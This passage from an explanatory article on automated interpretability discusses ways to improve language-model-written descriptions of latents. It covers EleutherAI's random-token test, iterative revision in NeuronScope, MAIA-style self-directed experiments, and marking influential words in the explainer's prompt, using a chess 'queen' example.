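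Before writing any description, a tool can also check whether short snippets are likely to be enough. EleutherAI looked for latents with at most twenty different tokens among the top 80% of their activations, put each of those tokens among 19 random ones, and measured how often the latent was still active. If it nearly always is, the surrounding text hardly matters and a one-token snippet would do. A substantial share of the latents that EleutherAI sampled from GPT-2's earlier layers passed this test. Failing it doesn't prove that a latent needs distant text, because the random tokens also replace the word immediately before the peak, but it would be a reason to show the explainer more.

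None of the text explainers described here can get more examples, but in *NeuronScope* a model revises each description based on how well earlier versions predicted activations on held-out texts. Five rounds raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.517 to 0.619 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B. But if the test texts never use "queen" outside chess, revision can't correct the mistake in the example above, because the description "the word 'queen'" already predicts every activation correctly.

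An explainer could learn more if it could choose its own experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system for image models in which GPT-4V can edit an image, measure how the unit's activation changes and use the result to plan its next test. A similar system for text could change the topic of the invented passage from chess to beekeeping, measure a sharp drop in the activation on "queen" and rule out royalty as the explanation.

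The prompt could also report such results without giving the explainer any tools. A program would find the important words in the same way as for importance colours, then mark them in the text:

```
She took up [[chess]] in May. On Sunday she lost her <<queen>> to
```

Here, square brackets mark a word that affects the activation, and angle brackets mark where the activation peaks. To save computation, a tool could do this only for latents that fail EleutherAI's test with random tokens.
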